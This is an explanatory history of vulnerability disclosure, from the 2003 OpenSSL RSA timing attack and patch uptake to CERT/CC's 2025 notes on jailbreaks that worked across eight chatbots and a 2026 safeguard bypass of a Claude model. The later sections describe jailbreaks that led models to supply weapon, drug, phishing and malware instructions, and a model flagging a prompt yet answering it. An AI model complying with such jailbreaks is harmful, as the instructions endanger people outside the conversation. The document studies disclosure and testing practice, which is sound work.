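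Some suppliers responded quickly. OpenPKG, a project that packaged software for Unix systems, had patched both OpenSSL and mod_ssl by 18 March. Gentoo (2003), a Linux distribution, published its OpenSSL update on 20 March. FreeBSD (2003) added the fix to its operating system on 21 March, and Apple published its advisory on 24 March.

On 19 March OpenSSL published another advisory, *Klima-Pokorny-Rosa attack on PKCS #1 v1.5 padding* (Moeller, 2003), about a second flaw. The attack on this flaw also used large numbers of connections to a server, but it relied on how OpenSSL responded to incorrectly formatted messages and could make the server perform a private-key operation for the attacker. Suppliers that had already shipped the blinding patch now needed to issue another update. OpenPKG published a further OpenSSL advisory on 20 March, according to *CVE-2003-0147*, an entry in CIRCL's vulnerability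 database. FreeBSD and Red Hat each covered both flaws in one advisory, so some of the delay saved their users from installing a second update.

CERT/CC published its own note on 25 March, 42 days after the first notices and within its 45-day limit, but 12 days after the paper and eight days after the patch. Anyone who followed the mailing lists would already have known about the attack. The note was useful for its vend, replies, which let administrators look up the products they used. CERT/CC kept updating it until August 2004, when it reached its 67th revision.

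### What the vendors answered

The note has 116 entries. CERT/CC marked 37 vendors as affected, 23 as not affected and 56 as unknown, so administrators couldn't learn from the note whether nearly half the vendors were affected. Of the 56 unknowns, 54 never supplied a statement. These included Cisco, Juniper and Check Point, whose equipment many companies relied on, and Sun, which had two weeks' notice before publication.

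Seven of the replies show how differently vendors responded:

| Vendor | Notified | CERT/CC's status | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 11 February | Affected | Patch available; new releases to follow |
| Netscape | 11 February | Not affected | Its libraries had used blinding since 1997 |
| RSA Security | 11 February | Not affected | SSL library blinded by default; developers had to enable it in the general library |
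| cryptlib | 11 February | Affected | No user had asked for blinding; using it required a manual change to the code |
| Microsoft | 11 February | Not affected | Not vulnerable to the two attacks in the paper; still assessing its implications |
| SGI | 12 March | Affected | Would not discuss flaws before completing its investigation and any necessary patches |
| GnuTLS | 15 April | Affected | Vulnerable for now; waiting for a repair in libgcrypt |

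CERT/CC's status labels need careful reading. It listed RSA Security as unaffected and cryptlib as affected, although cryptlib and RSA Security's general library both contained blinding that developers had to enable. SGI, which made Unix workstations and servers, advised customers to assume that every vulnerability was exploitable until it could tell them more. This advice was cautious, but it gave customers no way to decide which machine to deal with first.

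GnuTLS, a free alternative to OpenSSL, received its notice 63 days after libgcrypt, the library it depended on, and 33 days after the paper became public. Stunnel and mod_ssl, the two programs that Brumley and Boneh had successfully attacked, have no notification date. Their developers may have heard informally. Ralf Engelschall, who maintained mod_ssl, was also a member of the OpenSSL team. Still, the coordinator wrote to adns and apparently not to stunnel, which suggests that it chose recipients more from a general list of vendors than from the paper.

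Other replies were about how a product used its key. Several makers of remote-login software pointed out that version 2 of the SSH protocol uses the key only to sign data, part of which the key's owner generates at random, so an outsider can't choose the numbers that the attack requires. PuTTY's developer thought his program, a popular remote-login client for Windows, was safe because he had never made its RSA code faster, so it had none of the shortcuts that caused the leak. He planned to add blinding anyway, in case he later sped up the code.

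### Why one flaw needed several repairs

CERT/CC's advice to update OpenSSL for Apache 2.0 but mod_ssl for Apache 1.3 reflected the fact that Engelschall released mod_ssl separately from Apache itself.

The advice for version 1.3 was stricter than necessary. Mod_ssl used OpenSSL for the RSA calculation, so a repaired OpenSSL also protected version 1.3, as OpenPKG (2003) explained on 18 March. Engelschall released mod_ssl 2.8.13 the same day. It switched blinding on from within the module, which helped administrators who updated mod_ssl but kept an old copy of OpenSSL. Slackware's *mod_ssl RSA blinding fixes* (2003) therefore called the update a "double fix".

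The new module also included unrelated changes to memory handling. A list of corrections that a user soon posted on Gentoo's bug tracker included one for a crash (Ahlberg (2003), in *mod_ssl*). On 25 March, Ahlberg (2003), in *GLSA*, announced Gentoo's update, which went straight to version 2.8.14.

In February CERT/CC had expected the repair to take much more work. According to its leaked draft, the library had to support blinding and each application had to use it. The developers of every program built on OpenSSL, most of whom had a day's notice, would have had to change their code, and everyone who ran those programs would have had to install the new versions.

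OpenSSL's patch made this unnecessary. It marks each RSA key for blinding when a program creates the key in memory, and OpenSSL then blinds every private operation with that key unless the program opts out. Mark Cox, who like Engelschall was on the OpenSSL team, wrote in Red Hat's bug tracker, "Only OpenSSL will need to be updated" (Cox 2003, *New timing attack on OpenSSL applications*).

The default made a big difference for users of FreSSH, a remote-login program. Its developers told CERT/CC that they had written extra blinding code but weren't sure they would ever release another version. Users who installed the new OpenSSL were protected anyway. By contrast, nobody had used the option in cryptlib.

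The new default still did not reach every copy of OpenSSL. Many programs load a shared copy when they start, and Cox was right about these. Others have the library built in and keep the old code until somebody rebuilds them, so OpenSSL also told people to rebuild all affected applications. A running server also keeps the old library in memory after an administrator replaces the file on disk. Red Hat (2003) therefore told users to restart every service that used OpenSSL, or to reboot.

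### Releases, a faulty patch and late repairs, April to June

Red Hat published its updated packages on 1 April, 19 days after the paper. Soon afterwards, users began to hear that the update broke some programs. The March patch was unsafe for software that runs several threads, or parallel strands of work. Threads using the same key also shared its random blinding value, which changed after each use. If one thread changed the value while another was in the middle of a decryption, the second thread removed the wrong value and got a meaningless result.

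Nalin (2003) confirmed on a security mailing list that the blinding changes were unsafe for threaded programs and that corrected versions were coming, probably that Thursday. On a Dutch download server, someone added a warning to a copy of Laurie's patch that the patch might cause "unexplained errors" in running programs.

OpenSSL released the corrected versions, 0.9.7b and 0.9.6j, on Thursday 10 April (Levitte, 2003, *OpenSSL 0.9.7b and 0.9.6j released*), 58 days after CERT/CC had first notified it and 28 days after the paper. They were the first official releases that blinded by default. Only the thread that had set up the blinding used the stored value, and any other thread generated its own for each operation, which took more computation.

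If the developers had finished the patch in February, they could have tested it for several weeks before anyone outside knew of the attack. Instead, users of threaded programs ended up testing it on live systems. In May, one administrator told Red Hat that stunnel sometimes failed with Red Hat's patched package when about a hundred people were using stunnel to collect email. The logged errors dated from 16 May, more than five weeks after OpenSSL released the correction that the administrator believed would fix them.

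More fixes followed through the spring. SGI issued its advisory in May, and Slackware, another Linux distribution, released its mod_ssl update on 21 May, 69 days after Brumley's announcement. In its entry in CERT/CC's note, last updated on 13 June, Hitachi still promised fixes for its web server "shortly". Red Hat shipped a further set of OpenSSL packages on 23 June, 102 days after the announcement.

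## The servers that stayed unpatched and the leaks that came back

By the end of June 2003, many suppliers had shipped a version of OpenSSL with RSA blinding on by default. But some operators never installed the fix, and researchers kept finding new leaks in patched servers.

### No count of servers without blinding

Nobody seems to have published a count of the servers that still ran without blinding after March 2003. Counting them would have been hard because blinding affects only how long a server takes to reply. A surveyor would have had to time a great many connections to each server, much as an attacker would. For the better-studied flaws described below, one or two harmless connections were enough for a scanner to detect whether a server was vulnerable.

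The nearest substitute is the version number that many servers send to anyone who connects. Netcraft, a company that surveys websites, collected these numbers in October 2003. *Which OpenSSL are you running?*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, reported the totals. Of 50,891 sites, half showed version 0.9.6d or earlier, which OpenSSL had replaced in July 2002. Fewer than 3% (1,356 sites) showed one of the two newest versions. OpenSSL did not use blinding by default before versions 0.9.6j and 0.9.7b, so by these figures at least half the sites were open to the timing attack.

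The true share was probably lower. Suppliers often patch an old version without changing its number, as Netcraft explained in *Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL apparently still widely deployed on commerce sites*. A fully patched Red Hat 9 server would still have reported its OpenSSL version as 0.9.7a. Newer systems had also begun to hide the version number, which removed some of the best-maintained servers from the sample.

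Netcraft added a warning for sites at hosting companies. Some attacks needed a fast connection to the target, and every other machine in the same data centre had one. Attackers could often rent a server there by fraud and keep it for a few days, long enough for an attack that took about two hours.

### How operators responded to more visible flaws

The best evidence on patching at the time comes from an earlier OpenSSL flaw. On 30 July 2002, OpenSSL announced a bug that let an attacker take over a web server completely. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003), presented at the same conference as Brumley and Boneh's paper, followed 891 servers from that day. Rescorla had found them by searching Google for 10,000 random dictionary words together with "https". He tested each server for the bug itself twice a day, so a patched server counted as patched whatever version it reported.

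After one week, operators had fixed 23% of the servers. After two weeks they had fixed fewer than a third, and after three weeks they had almost stopped. This curve fitted the first month well:

$$V(t) = 36\,e^{-0.11t} + 60$$

Here $V$ is the percentage of servers still vulnerable and $t$ is the number of days since the announcement. The first term is the percentage whose operators were going to act but hadn't yet, and it halves about every six days. The 60 is the percentage whose operators, on this trend, would never act.

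Then, on 13 September, a worm called Slapper began spreading through the same bug. A second wave of patching followed, and it levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. Rescorla inferred that operators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who respond when they hear of a flaw, those who respond when someone starts exploiting it, and those who don't respond at all. He cautioned that this was a single event.

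Operators who wait for an exploit before patching are not necessarily careless, because a first patch can introduce new bugs. OpenSSL's first repair in 2002 let attackers crash a server, and its March 2003 patch broke threaded programs. But few people who installed the first repair in 2002 also installed the second, and four weeks after the announcement, under 5% of the servers ran the version that also fixed the crash. An operator who installed the first blinding patch in March 2003 and never updated it would have kept its threading bug.

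Operator size made a large difference. After 27 days, 71% of servers in networks with one to four of the sampled machines were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of the 69 servers at Verio, a big hosting company. Another hosting company did nothing until the worm appeared and then fixed every machine. One decision by a large host could therefore protect dozens of customers or leave them exposed.

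Few operators also used the easiest protection. The bug affected only servers that offered SSL 2.0, an obsolete version of the protocol, and an operator could turn that version off by editing one line and restarting the server. Only five of the 891 servers consistently appeared to have done so. More than 90% of suppliers' advisories had not mentioned that only servers offering SSL 2.0 were at risk, so Rescorla thought most operators didn't know this.

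Rescorla's results also give a rough check on Netcraft's numbers. In the autumn of 2002, about a third of the servers he sampled still had the bug that Slapper exploited. A year later, half the sites in Netcraft's survey announced versions that contained it. The vulnerable share is unlikely to have grown in that year, so version numbers probably overstated it by 15 percentage points or more, although the two samples differed.

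The response to the timing flaw was probably slower than the one in 2002. Suppliers shipped updates within two days of the 2002 announcement, but some took weeks or months in 2003. The timing attack was harder to carry out and sounded more academic, and no worm followed to prompt the second group to update. But anyone who later updated OpenSSL for an unrelated reason also got blinding, even if they had never heard of it.

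### A flaw that a patch alone could not fix

In September 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of Linux, changed Debian's copy of OpenSSL to silence a warning from a testing tool. The change removed almost all the randomness from the keys the software generated. For a given key length, a Debian machine could produce only a few hundred thousand different keys, so an attacker could compute them all in advance. Luciano Bello noticed the problem in May 2008.

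To recover, operators had to install the patch, generate a new key and usually obtain a new certificate, which is a certificate authority's statement that a key belongs to a website. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) checked about 50,000 web servers almost every day for 173 days. They took their list from the encrypted traffic of a large university, so it favoured servers that people used. They computed the weak keys and compared them with the public key each server presented.

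They found weak keys on 751 servers. By the end, operators had replaced the keys on 507, while 206 still had weak keys and 38 had stopped responding. Operators kept replacing keys at a noticeable rate for almost six months, unlike in 2002, when the curve started steep and ended flat. This was probably in part because certificates expire after a year or two, which forces their owners to act.

Certificate expiry did not always remove a weak key. In 34 cases, an operator changed certificates and still had a weak key, and in 24 of those, a certificate authority had signed the same weak key again. Some authorities were checking for weak keys by then, but they either did not check every time or missed some.

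Some of the gaps lasted much longer. Many people believed that the Debian bug affected only RSA keys. In 2022 the researcher Hanno Böck pointed out that it also affected elliptic-curve keys, a newer and shorter kind. That year, in the incident report *Let's Encrypt*, agabbitas acknowledged to Mozilla that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, had certified weak elliptic-curve keys. In *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, Böck (2024) reported that hundreds of systems for signing email still used weak keys from the 2008 bug in early 2024. Vulnerable hosts included Cisco, Oracle and GitHub, so even a large security staff may not check every old key.

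### Heartbleed and the effect of writing to operators

Heartbleed, a bug that OpenSSL announced on 7 April 2014, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the private key. Google found it on 21 March, and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. OpenSSL told several Linux suppliers less than a day before publication and gave others, including Ubuntu and Cisco, no advance notice.

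Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. Within 22 hours of the announcement, all but five of the top 100 sites were safe. When the researchers began their own scans after two days, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. By 4 June the figure had fallen to 3.1%, mostly in the first two weeks.

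Operators had thus fixed roughly 87% to 94% of the vulnerable popular sites within two months, a far better result than in 2002. Heartbleed had worldwide publicity, and by then many systems could update themselves. But attackers were also quick. In the network traffic the researchers examined, the first attempt to exploit the bug came 21.5 hours after the announcement, and they found no sign of earlier attempts.

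Operators were much worse at replacing certificates and keys than at patching. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of the sites that replaced them kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless. Patching alone was also not enough for the 2003 timing flaw, since blinding could not protect a server whose key somebody had already extracted.

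Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers tested whether writing to operators would help. They found contact addresses for the networks that hosted about 150,000 vulnerable machines and divided the contacts at random into two groups, writing to the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. The message listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide. After eight days, just before the second group got its message, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second. The researchers described this as a 47% increase, a relative figure that corresponds to about 13 more contacts in every 100.

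Both groups later reached about 57%. The test shows that a direct message made operators act sooner, but it cannot show whether the messages raised the final total, because every contact had received one by then. It also counted a contact as having responded once they patched one machine, even if many others remained unpatched.

All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. They most often said that a customer controlled the machines still unpatched or that their own scan had missed them. General publicity doesn't solve either problem, but a list of specific addresses solves at least the second. Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues wrote that in the first studies, such messages had helped a significant fraction of operators but left the vast majority of systems unpatched. They ran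 their own test on more than 24,000 domains to find out why.

The number of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed fell quickly at first, then slowly. The security firm Errata saw its count drop from 600,000 to 320,000 in the first month, according to TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers*. Paganini (2017), in *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability*, reported that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 238,000 vulnerable services in November 2015 and about 200,000 in January 2017, a fall of only 16% in 14 months.

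The owners of many of these machines probably had no patch to install. In a full scan on 24 April 2014, Durumeric and colleagues found that 56% of the vulnerable machines were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. Whoever had repaired the original software could not fix these devices, just as a developer who fixes an AI model cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

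A raw count of unpatched servers is a poor measure of the harm they could cause, because some of them hardly matter. CERT.at (2017), Austria's computer emergency team, examined the vulnerable Austrian web domains and found that two servers hosted most of them. One held unused domains, and the other displayed a notice that the domain was for sale. But Rescorla had found universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers among the servers still vulnerable to the 2002 bug.

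These studies suggest that the first few weeks after a fix matter most to a finder deciding when to publish. Rescorla concluded that keeping the details secret for more than a month after the fix achieved nothing, because almost everyone who was going to install it had done so by then. He also argued that publishing before a fix exists hurts the most diligent operators, who would patch at once but have to wait. On that view, the three days between Brumley's announcement and OpenSSL's patch harmed those operators, though probably only slightly, given how much work the attack took.

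### New leaks in patched servers

Blinding did what its designers intended, but researchers later found leaks in other parts of the process, and each needed its own repair.

The first was the flaw Moeller had announced two days after the blinding patch, and CERT/CC published a note on it in April. It concerned what a server did after decrypting. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher had shown that a server leaks information if it reacts differently to correctly and incorrectly formatted messages. The designers of TLS could have switched to a newer format that resists this attack, but they kept the old one and told programmers to make all failures look alike.

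OpenSSL's programmers had stopped the server from revealing whether a message was badly formatted, but they had overlooked a version number inside the message. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations disclose side channel information via PKCS #1 v1.5 version number* (2003), a server with this flaw sent a distinctive error when the number was wrong. In ideal laboratory conditions, an attack typically took about 55 hours and 13 million attempts. Blinding did not help, because the server leaked the information after decrypting the message. OpenSSL's developers fixed the leak by making the server treat a wrong version number like any other formatting error.

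Netcraft's *Recent attacks against OpenSSL likely to be applicable to other SSL implementations* rated the timing attack as more serious than the newer one because it exposed the key itself and potentially every session, while the newer attack exposed one session at a time. But about two-thirds of a random sample of public sites appeared to have the newer flaw. Cryptlib, which had been vulnerable to the timing attack, was safe from the newer attack because it returned only yes or no, without details of the error.

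In 2007 Onur Acıiçmez and Werner Schindler reported a leak in the extra reductions, the occasional subtractions that remained in OpenSSL's code after blinding was added. A hostile program on the same computer could watch the processor and learn when individual subtractions happened. Even with blinding, the server used the same secret exponent every time, and the pattern of subtractions could reveal it. OpenSSL rewrote the code so that the processor followed the same steps whether or not a subtraction was needed.

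The CERT Coordination Center's *RSA key reconstruction vulnerability* (2007) shows how little attention this leak received. Of the 64 vendors in the note, CERT/CC marked OpenSSL as affected and the other 63 as unknown. Of these 63, only cryptlib's developers sent a statement. They said the leak was one of a large class that modern processors make possible, and that programmers could probably work around this one. In their view, the only complete defence was to keep secrets off machines where an attacker could run programs.

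The 2011 leak was in OpenSSL's elliptic-curve code, and the 2003 patch had changed only the RSA code. Each elliptic-curve signature depends on a fresh secret number. Billy Bob Brumley, who is not the Brumley of the 2003 attack, and Nicola Tuveri showed that OpenSSL made certain of these signatures slightly faster when that number was shorter. By timing enough signatures, an attacker could work out the server's private key. The fix was to give the secret number a fixed length before using it.

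The most awkward case for blinding is the Marvin attack, which Hubert Kario of Red Hat published in 2023. Kario found that several widely used libraries still revealed, through tiny timing differences, whether a decrypted message had the right format. Bleichenbacher had used error messages to learn the same thing 25 years earlier. Programmers had since made those messages identical, but the time taken to produce them still varied.

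In OpenSSL, part of the leak was in the last step of blinding, which removes the random value. The software was then handling a number that the sender had influenced, and the time it took depended slightly on that number's size. Adding randomness at the start could not have prevented this, so OpenSSL's developers had to write a routine that removes the random value in constant time.

### Removing RSA decryption

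All the RSA leaks that outsiders could exploit over a network depended on the protocol's requirement that a server use its private key to decrypt any number sent to it. Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret, avoids this. The browser and the server each generate a temporary secret and exchange values derived from it, then each combines its own secret with the other's value to compute the same shared secret. The server uses its long-term key only to sign its part of the exchange, which proves its identity. Someone who later steals that key can impersonate the server but cannot decrypt recorded traffic, a property called forward secrecy.

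SSL had long offered forward secrecy as an option, but operators adopted it slowly. In 2008, 30% of the servers that Yilek and colleagues surveyed chose it when their test program connected, but Internet Explorer could not use it with ordinary RSA certificates. In May 2014, a month after Heartbleed had shown how easily a key could leak, only 44% of the connections that Durumeric and colleagues observed had forward secrecy. That share barely changed between May and August, so even a widely publicised disaster did not persuade many more operators to change an optional setting.

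TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, removed RSA key exchange, so a server that supports only TLS 1.3 never uses its private key to decrypt a number sent by a client. Bleichenbacher's attack, Brumley and Boneh's attack and the network form of Marvin all depend on that decryption, so they don't work against such a server, and neither would any undiscovered attack that depends on it. The server may still sign with an RSA key, so its signing code needs protection.

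The removal of RSA key exchange came 15 years after the timing attack and 20 years after Bleichenbacher's. In 2016 a banking industry group had asked the IETF to keep it, because banks used their servers' private keys to inspect traffic inside their own networks. Removing a mechanism often takes away something that customers rely on, which a software patch rarely does.

The new standard also left servers already in use unchanged. By 2024 about 70% of the popular sites in SSL Pulse, a monthly survey, supported TLS 1.3, but most also kept TLS 1.2 for older browsers. If a server still accepts RSA key exchange under TLS 1.2, an attacker can request it, even if every ordinary visitor uses the newer protocol. The server depends on its patches for protection until the operator turns RSA key exchange off.

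The history of SSL 2.0 suggests how long that can take. Rescorla noted that browsers able to use its successor had existed since 1996, and the Slapper worm gave operators a good reason to disable SSL 2.0 in 2002. Many years later, Kopriva, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, counted more than 320,000 web servers that still supported it in January of one year and about 145,000 that December.

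## CERT/CC's 2025 notice about two jailbreaks in eight AI services

In April 2025, 22 years after its note on the timing flaw, CERT/CC published one about jailbreaks and followed much the same procedure. It told the vendors privately, waited, and then listed each of them with its reply. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, covers two jailbreaks. The first worked on eight AI services and the second on seven of those eight. (The title uses "GPT" loosely, for chatbots of every make.)

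CERT/CC and its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, had been thinking about such reports for some time. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) presents a thought experiment about what would change if machine learning flaws received identifiers, as software flaws do. By the summer of 2023 the institute's researchers saw an urgent need for a team to respond to AI security incidents, and a little over six months later the institute was running one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

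### An earlier note with one vendor

CERT/CC had already published a note about a jailbreak that January, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025). It had notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January, 45 days later, as its policy prescribes. David Kuszmar, who reported that jailbreak, also reported the first of the two in the April note. Jacob Liddle reported the second.

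CERT/CC's staff tried the January jailbreak on ChatGPT. Several times in a row, ChatGPT deleted their prompt, marked it as a violation of the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. One safeguard had evidently flagged the request as forbidden, but it did not stop the model from replying.

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and quoted a spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly making its models more robust. The spokesperson did not mention any particular change. Lower on the same page, OpenAI's status is listed as "unknown", with a note that CERT/CC had received no statement from the company. The spokesperson probably replied by some route other than the form that fills in the vendor entries. Some vendors marked "unknown" in the April note may therefore have replied too.

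### Fifty days' notice

On 6 March 2025 CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI about the two jailbreaks. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, which it listed as the vendor of the chatbot Grok, on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, 50 days after the first notifications and five days later than its default of 45 days.

In some ways this disclosure went better than the one in 2003. X had the shortest notice of the seven, but it still got 17 days, while most vendors in 2003 got a single day before Brumley and Boneh's paper came out. CERT/CC also gave 25 April as the date the jailbreaks became public, so its note appeared on time, whereas its 2003 note was 12 days late.

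But a late notice can do more damage with a jailbreak than with a server flaw. An administrator who installed OpenSSL's patch protected that server's users, whatever other administrators did. The potential victims of a jailbreak are often people who don't use the service, and someone who wants forbidden instructions needs only one chatbot that will give them. CERT/CC didn't tell X until 33 days after it told the first group, so any repairs the others made in that time gave those potential victims limited protection.

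This also helps explain why CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

### Eight services, seven entries and one statement

CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It listed all but Meta AI for the second, and did not say whether that jailbreak had failed on Meta AI or nobody had tried it there.

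The vendor entries do not match this list well. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, has no entry, so a reader cannot tell whether CERT/CC notified it. CERT/CC may have expected a fix by OpenAI to reach Copilot, which relied on OpenAI's models. That assumption would be risky because a company that builds on someone else's model can add its own safeguards and may switch to a new version later than the model's developer does.

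Six of the seven vendors with entries are marked "unknown" and have no statement. Yet in the section on remedies, CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It did not name them. Perhaps they replied informally, as OpenAI's spokesperson seems to have done in January, or asked CERT/CC not to publish their replies. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school or business could not find out from the note which ones were safer.

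The only published statement is DeepSeek's, dated 27 March. CERT/CC marked DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak and "unknown" for the second, although the text of its notice lists DeepSeek as affected by both.

The contradiction is worse in the machine-readable version of the note. Many organisations use programs that read such files and warn them when a product they run has a flaw. CERT/CC explained in the file that it supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so the six vendors whose status is unknown are left out. The file lists only DeepSeek for the first jailbreak, as not affected, and no vendor for the second. A program reading this file would find no affected product, even though the accompanying text names eight services.

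### DeepSeek's objection

The example in the report apparently included text from DeepSeek's model that looked like its "internal parameters" and "system prompt", the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. DeepSeek said in its statement that the model had made this text up, so no real information had leaked. It concluded that the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

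The first point is plausible. Language models do invent such text, and DeepSeek, unlike outsiders, could compare the example with its real instructions. But the point responds to a charge that CERT/CC did not make in the published note. The note was about instructions for making weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malware, which a model can supply without revealing anything about itself.

In its second point, DeepSeek concedes that the jailbreak worked. It described a traditional jailbreak as "bypassing security restrictions through specific contexts", which is enough to count as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's broad definition. That definition doesn't require a fault in the architecture, and the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) had already applied it to machine learning. By that definition DeepSeek was affected, so "not affected" is the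 wrong label for its reply.

Still, DeepSeek had a reasonable worry. If every prompt that gets past a safeguard is a vulnerability, vendors and coordinators could face an endless list of entries, most of them trivial variations. The number of reports may well grow, since FLARE-AI, a newer reporting system, now passes them to CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. Coordinators need a way to decide which reports deserve a note.

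The same wording had worked on models from several companies, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". This is a good argument against the idea that each company merely had a gap in its own filters, because one text would be unlikely to work on all of them if the gaps were unrelated.

However, it doesn't establish that the architecture is at fault. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so a shared weakness could come from the text or from the refusal training. CERT/CC also described the evidence inconsistently. It wrote in the overview that the jailbreaks worked with "almost the exact same" wording, but dropped the "almost" in the description. If the finders had to adjust the wording for each service, the argument for a common cause is somewhat weaker.

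In 2003 a vendor could settle this kind of question by checking whether its code used the two shortcuts behind the timing leak. Nobody has identified the corresponding part of the eight chatbots. The evidence supports calling the jailbreaks vulnerabilities, probably with a shared cause, but it does not establish what that cause is.

### Why a repair is hard to record

The two notes have the same layout, but CERT/CC could fill in much more of it in 2003:

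| | Timing flaw, 2003 | Two jailbreaks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What was vulnerable | OpenSSL up to versions 0.9.6i and 0.9.7a | Eight services, with no model versions |
| Remedy | Blinding, on by default from 0.9.6j and 0.9.7b | Unspecified changes to some services |
| Reason for "not affected" | Often a technical fact that others could check | DeepSeek's view of how to classify the report |
| Identifier in the public CVE catalogue | CVE-2003-0147 | None |
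| Severity score | Yes | None |
| Vendors marked "unknown" | 56 of 116 | 6 of 7 |
| Last revision | 17 months after publication | 4 days after publication |

The 2003 note also lacked statements from many vendors, 19 of the 37 that CERT/CC marked as affected. But for 18 of those 19, CERT/CC could link to a public notice about the repair, such as Debian's security advisory. Suppliers of installed software have to announce a patch because their customers must install it. A company that changes its own hosted chatbot doesn't need its customers to do anything, so it has no practical reason to publish an advisory. If it doesn't answer the coordinator either, the coordinator usually has no public notice to link to.

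Version numbers are hard to supply because a service name such as Gemini or Claude covers several models, the standing instructions each receives, and the classifiers around them. The company can change any of these overnight and keep the name. It may also give different users different versions while it tests a change. Vendors could do better than they did in April 2025, since many let paying software developers select a dated version of a model. A note could have recorded those dates, though the classifiers would still have had no public version.

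Describing a jailbreak fix can also help attackers get around it. A company that publishes exactly what its classifier now blocks tells attackers what to rephrase. OpenSSL could publish every detail of blinding because knowing the method doesn't help an attacker. AI vendors therefore have a legitimate reason to be vague, but readers of a vague announcement can't tell whether the vendor has blocked a whole class of prompts or only the one in the report.

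In 2003, some vendors could support a claim of "not affected" by pointing to something their product did not do. The makers of TTSSH, a remote-login program, explained that it acted only as the client, so nobody could make it perform hundreds of thousands of private-key operations. Ingrian Networks did its RSA calculations in dedicated hardware, which lacked the two software shortcuts. Others only asserted that they were safe. By contrast, every chatbot has to accept whatever text its users type, so a chatbot's developer can only report having tried the jailbreak and seen the model refuse.

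That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. A prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose that after a repair a jailbreak still works with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. Someone who tries it $n$ times will see only refusals with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a jailbreak still works 5% of the time after a repair, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 36% chance of seeing no success and wrongly concluding that the repair is complete. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 refusals in a row. Testing both jailbreaks on all the services that CERT/CC named would take 15 sets of tests, or 4,485 attempts, and would cover only the original wording. An attacker facing a 1% success rate would need 100 attempts on average, which a simple program can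 make quickly unless the company notices and closes the account.

According to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), a report about a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, a basic difference from ordinary software, where one reproducible failure is enough to prove a bug. A claim of repair should also have to meet such a threshold. A useful entry would give the date, the version tested, and the number of attempts and successes before and after the change.

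Outsiders could not easily test a server for blinding in 2003 either, but its administrator could usually find out by checking which version of OpenSSL it ran. A business that uses a hosted chatbot has no similar way to check.

### No published retest

Nobody seems to have published a retest of the eight services with the two jailbreaks. CERT/CC did not describe any test of its own in the April note, before or after the vendors changed their services, although it had tested the single jailbreak in January. Its statement that the changes would prevent the jailbreaks is therefore based on what vendors told it.

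Kuszmar wrote about the subject again in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in July 2026. According to AInauten News' summary, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), he had found several systemic weaknesses that affected nearly all major models, and he called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. The article opens with a scene from the previous autumn, when an AI-driven character in the video game Fortnite gave him and a colleague dangerous instructions. So at least one widely used product still had weak safeguards months after CERT/CC's note, but the anecdote doesn't show whether the repairs to the eight services were still working.

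A retest today would come too late to answer that. If a current model refused, the cause could be the April 2025 repair or any change its developer has made since. If it complied, the developer might have repaired the flaw and then reintroduced it by training a new model. Someone would have had to run the same prompts against the same services shortly before and after each change, and only the vendors knew when those changes took place.

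## The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

A jailbreak report in June 2026 had far larger consequences than the two in CERT/CC's 2025 notice. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted who could use it, apparently because someone had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers, retrained a safeguard classifier, and restored access on 1 July.

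### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend software. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

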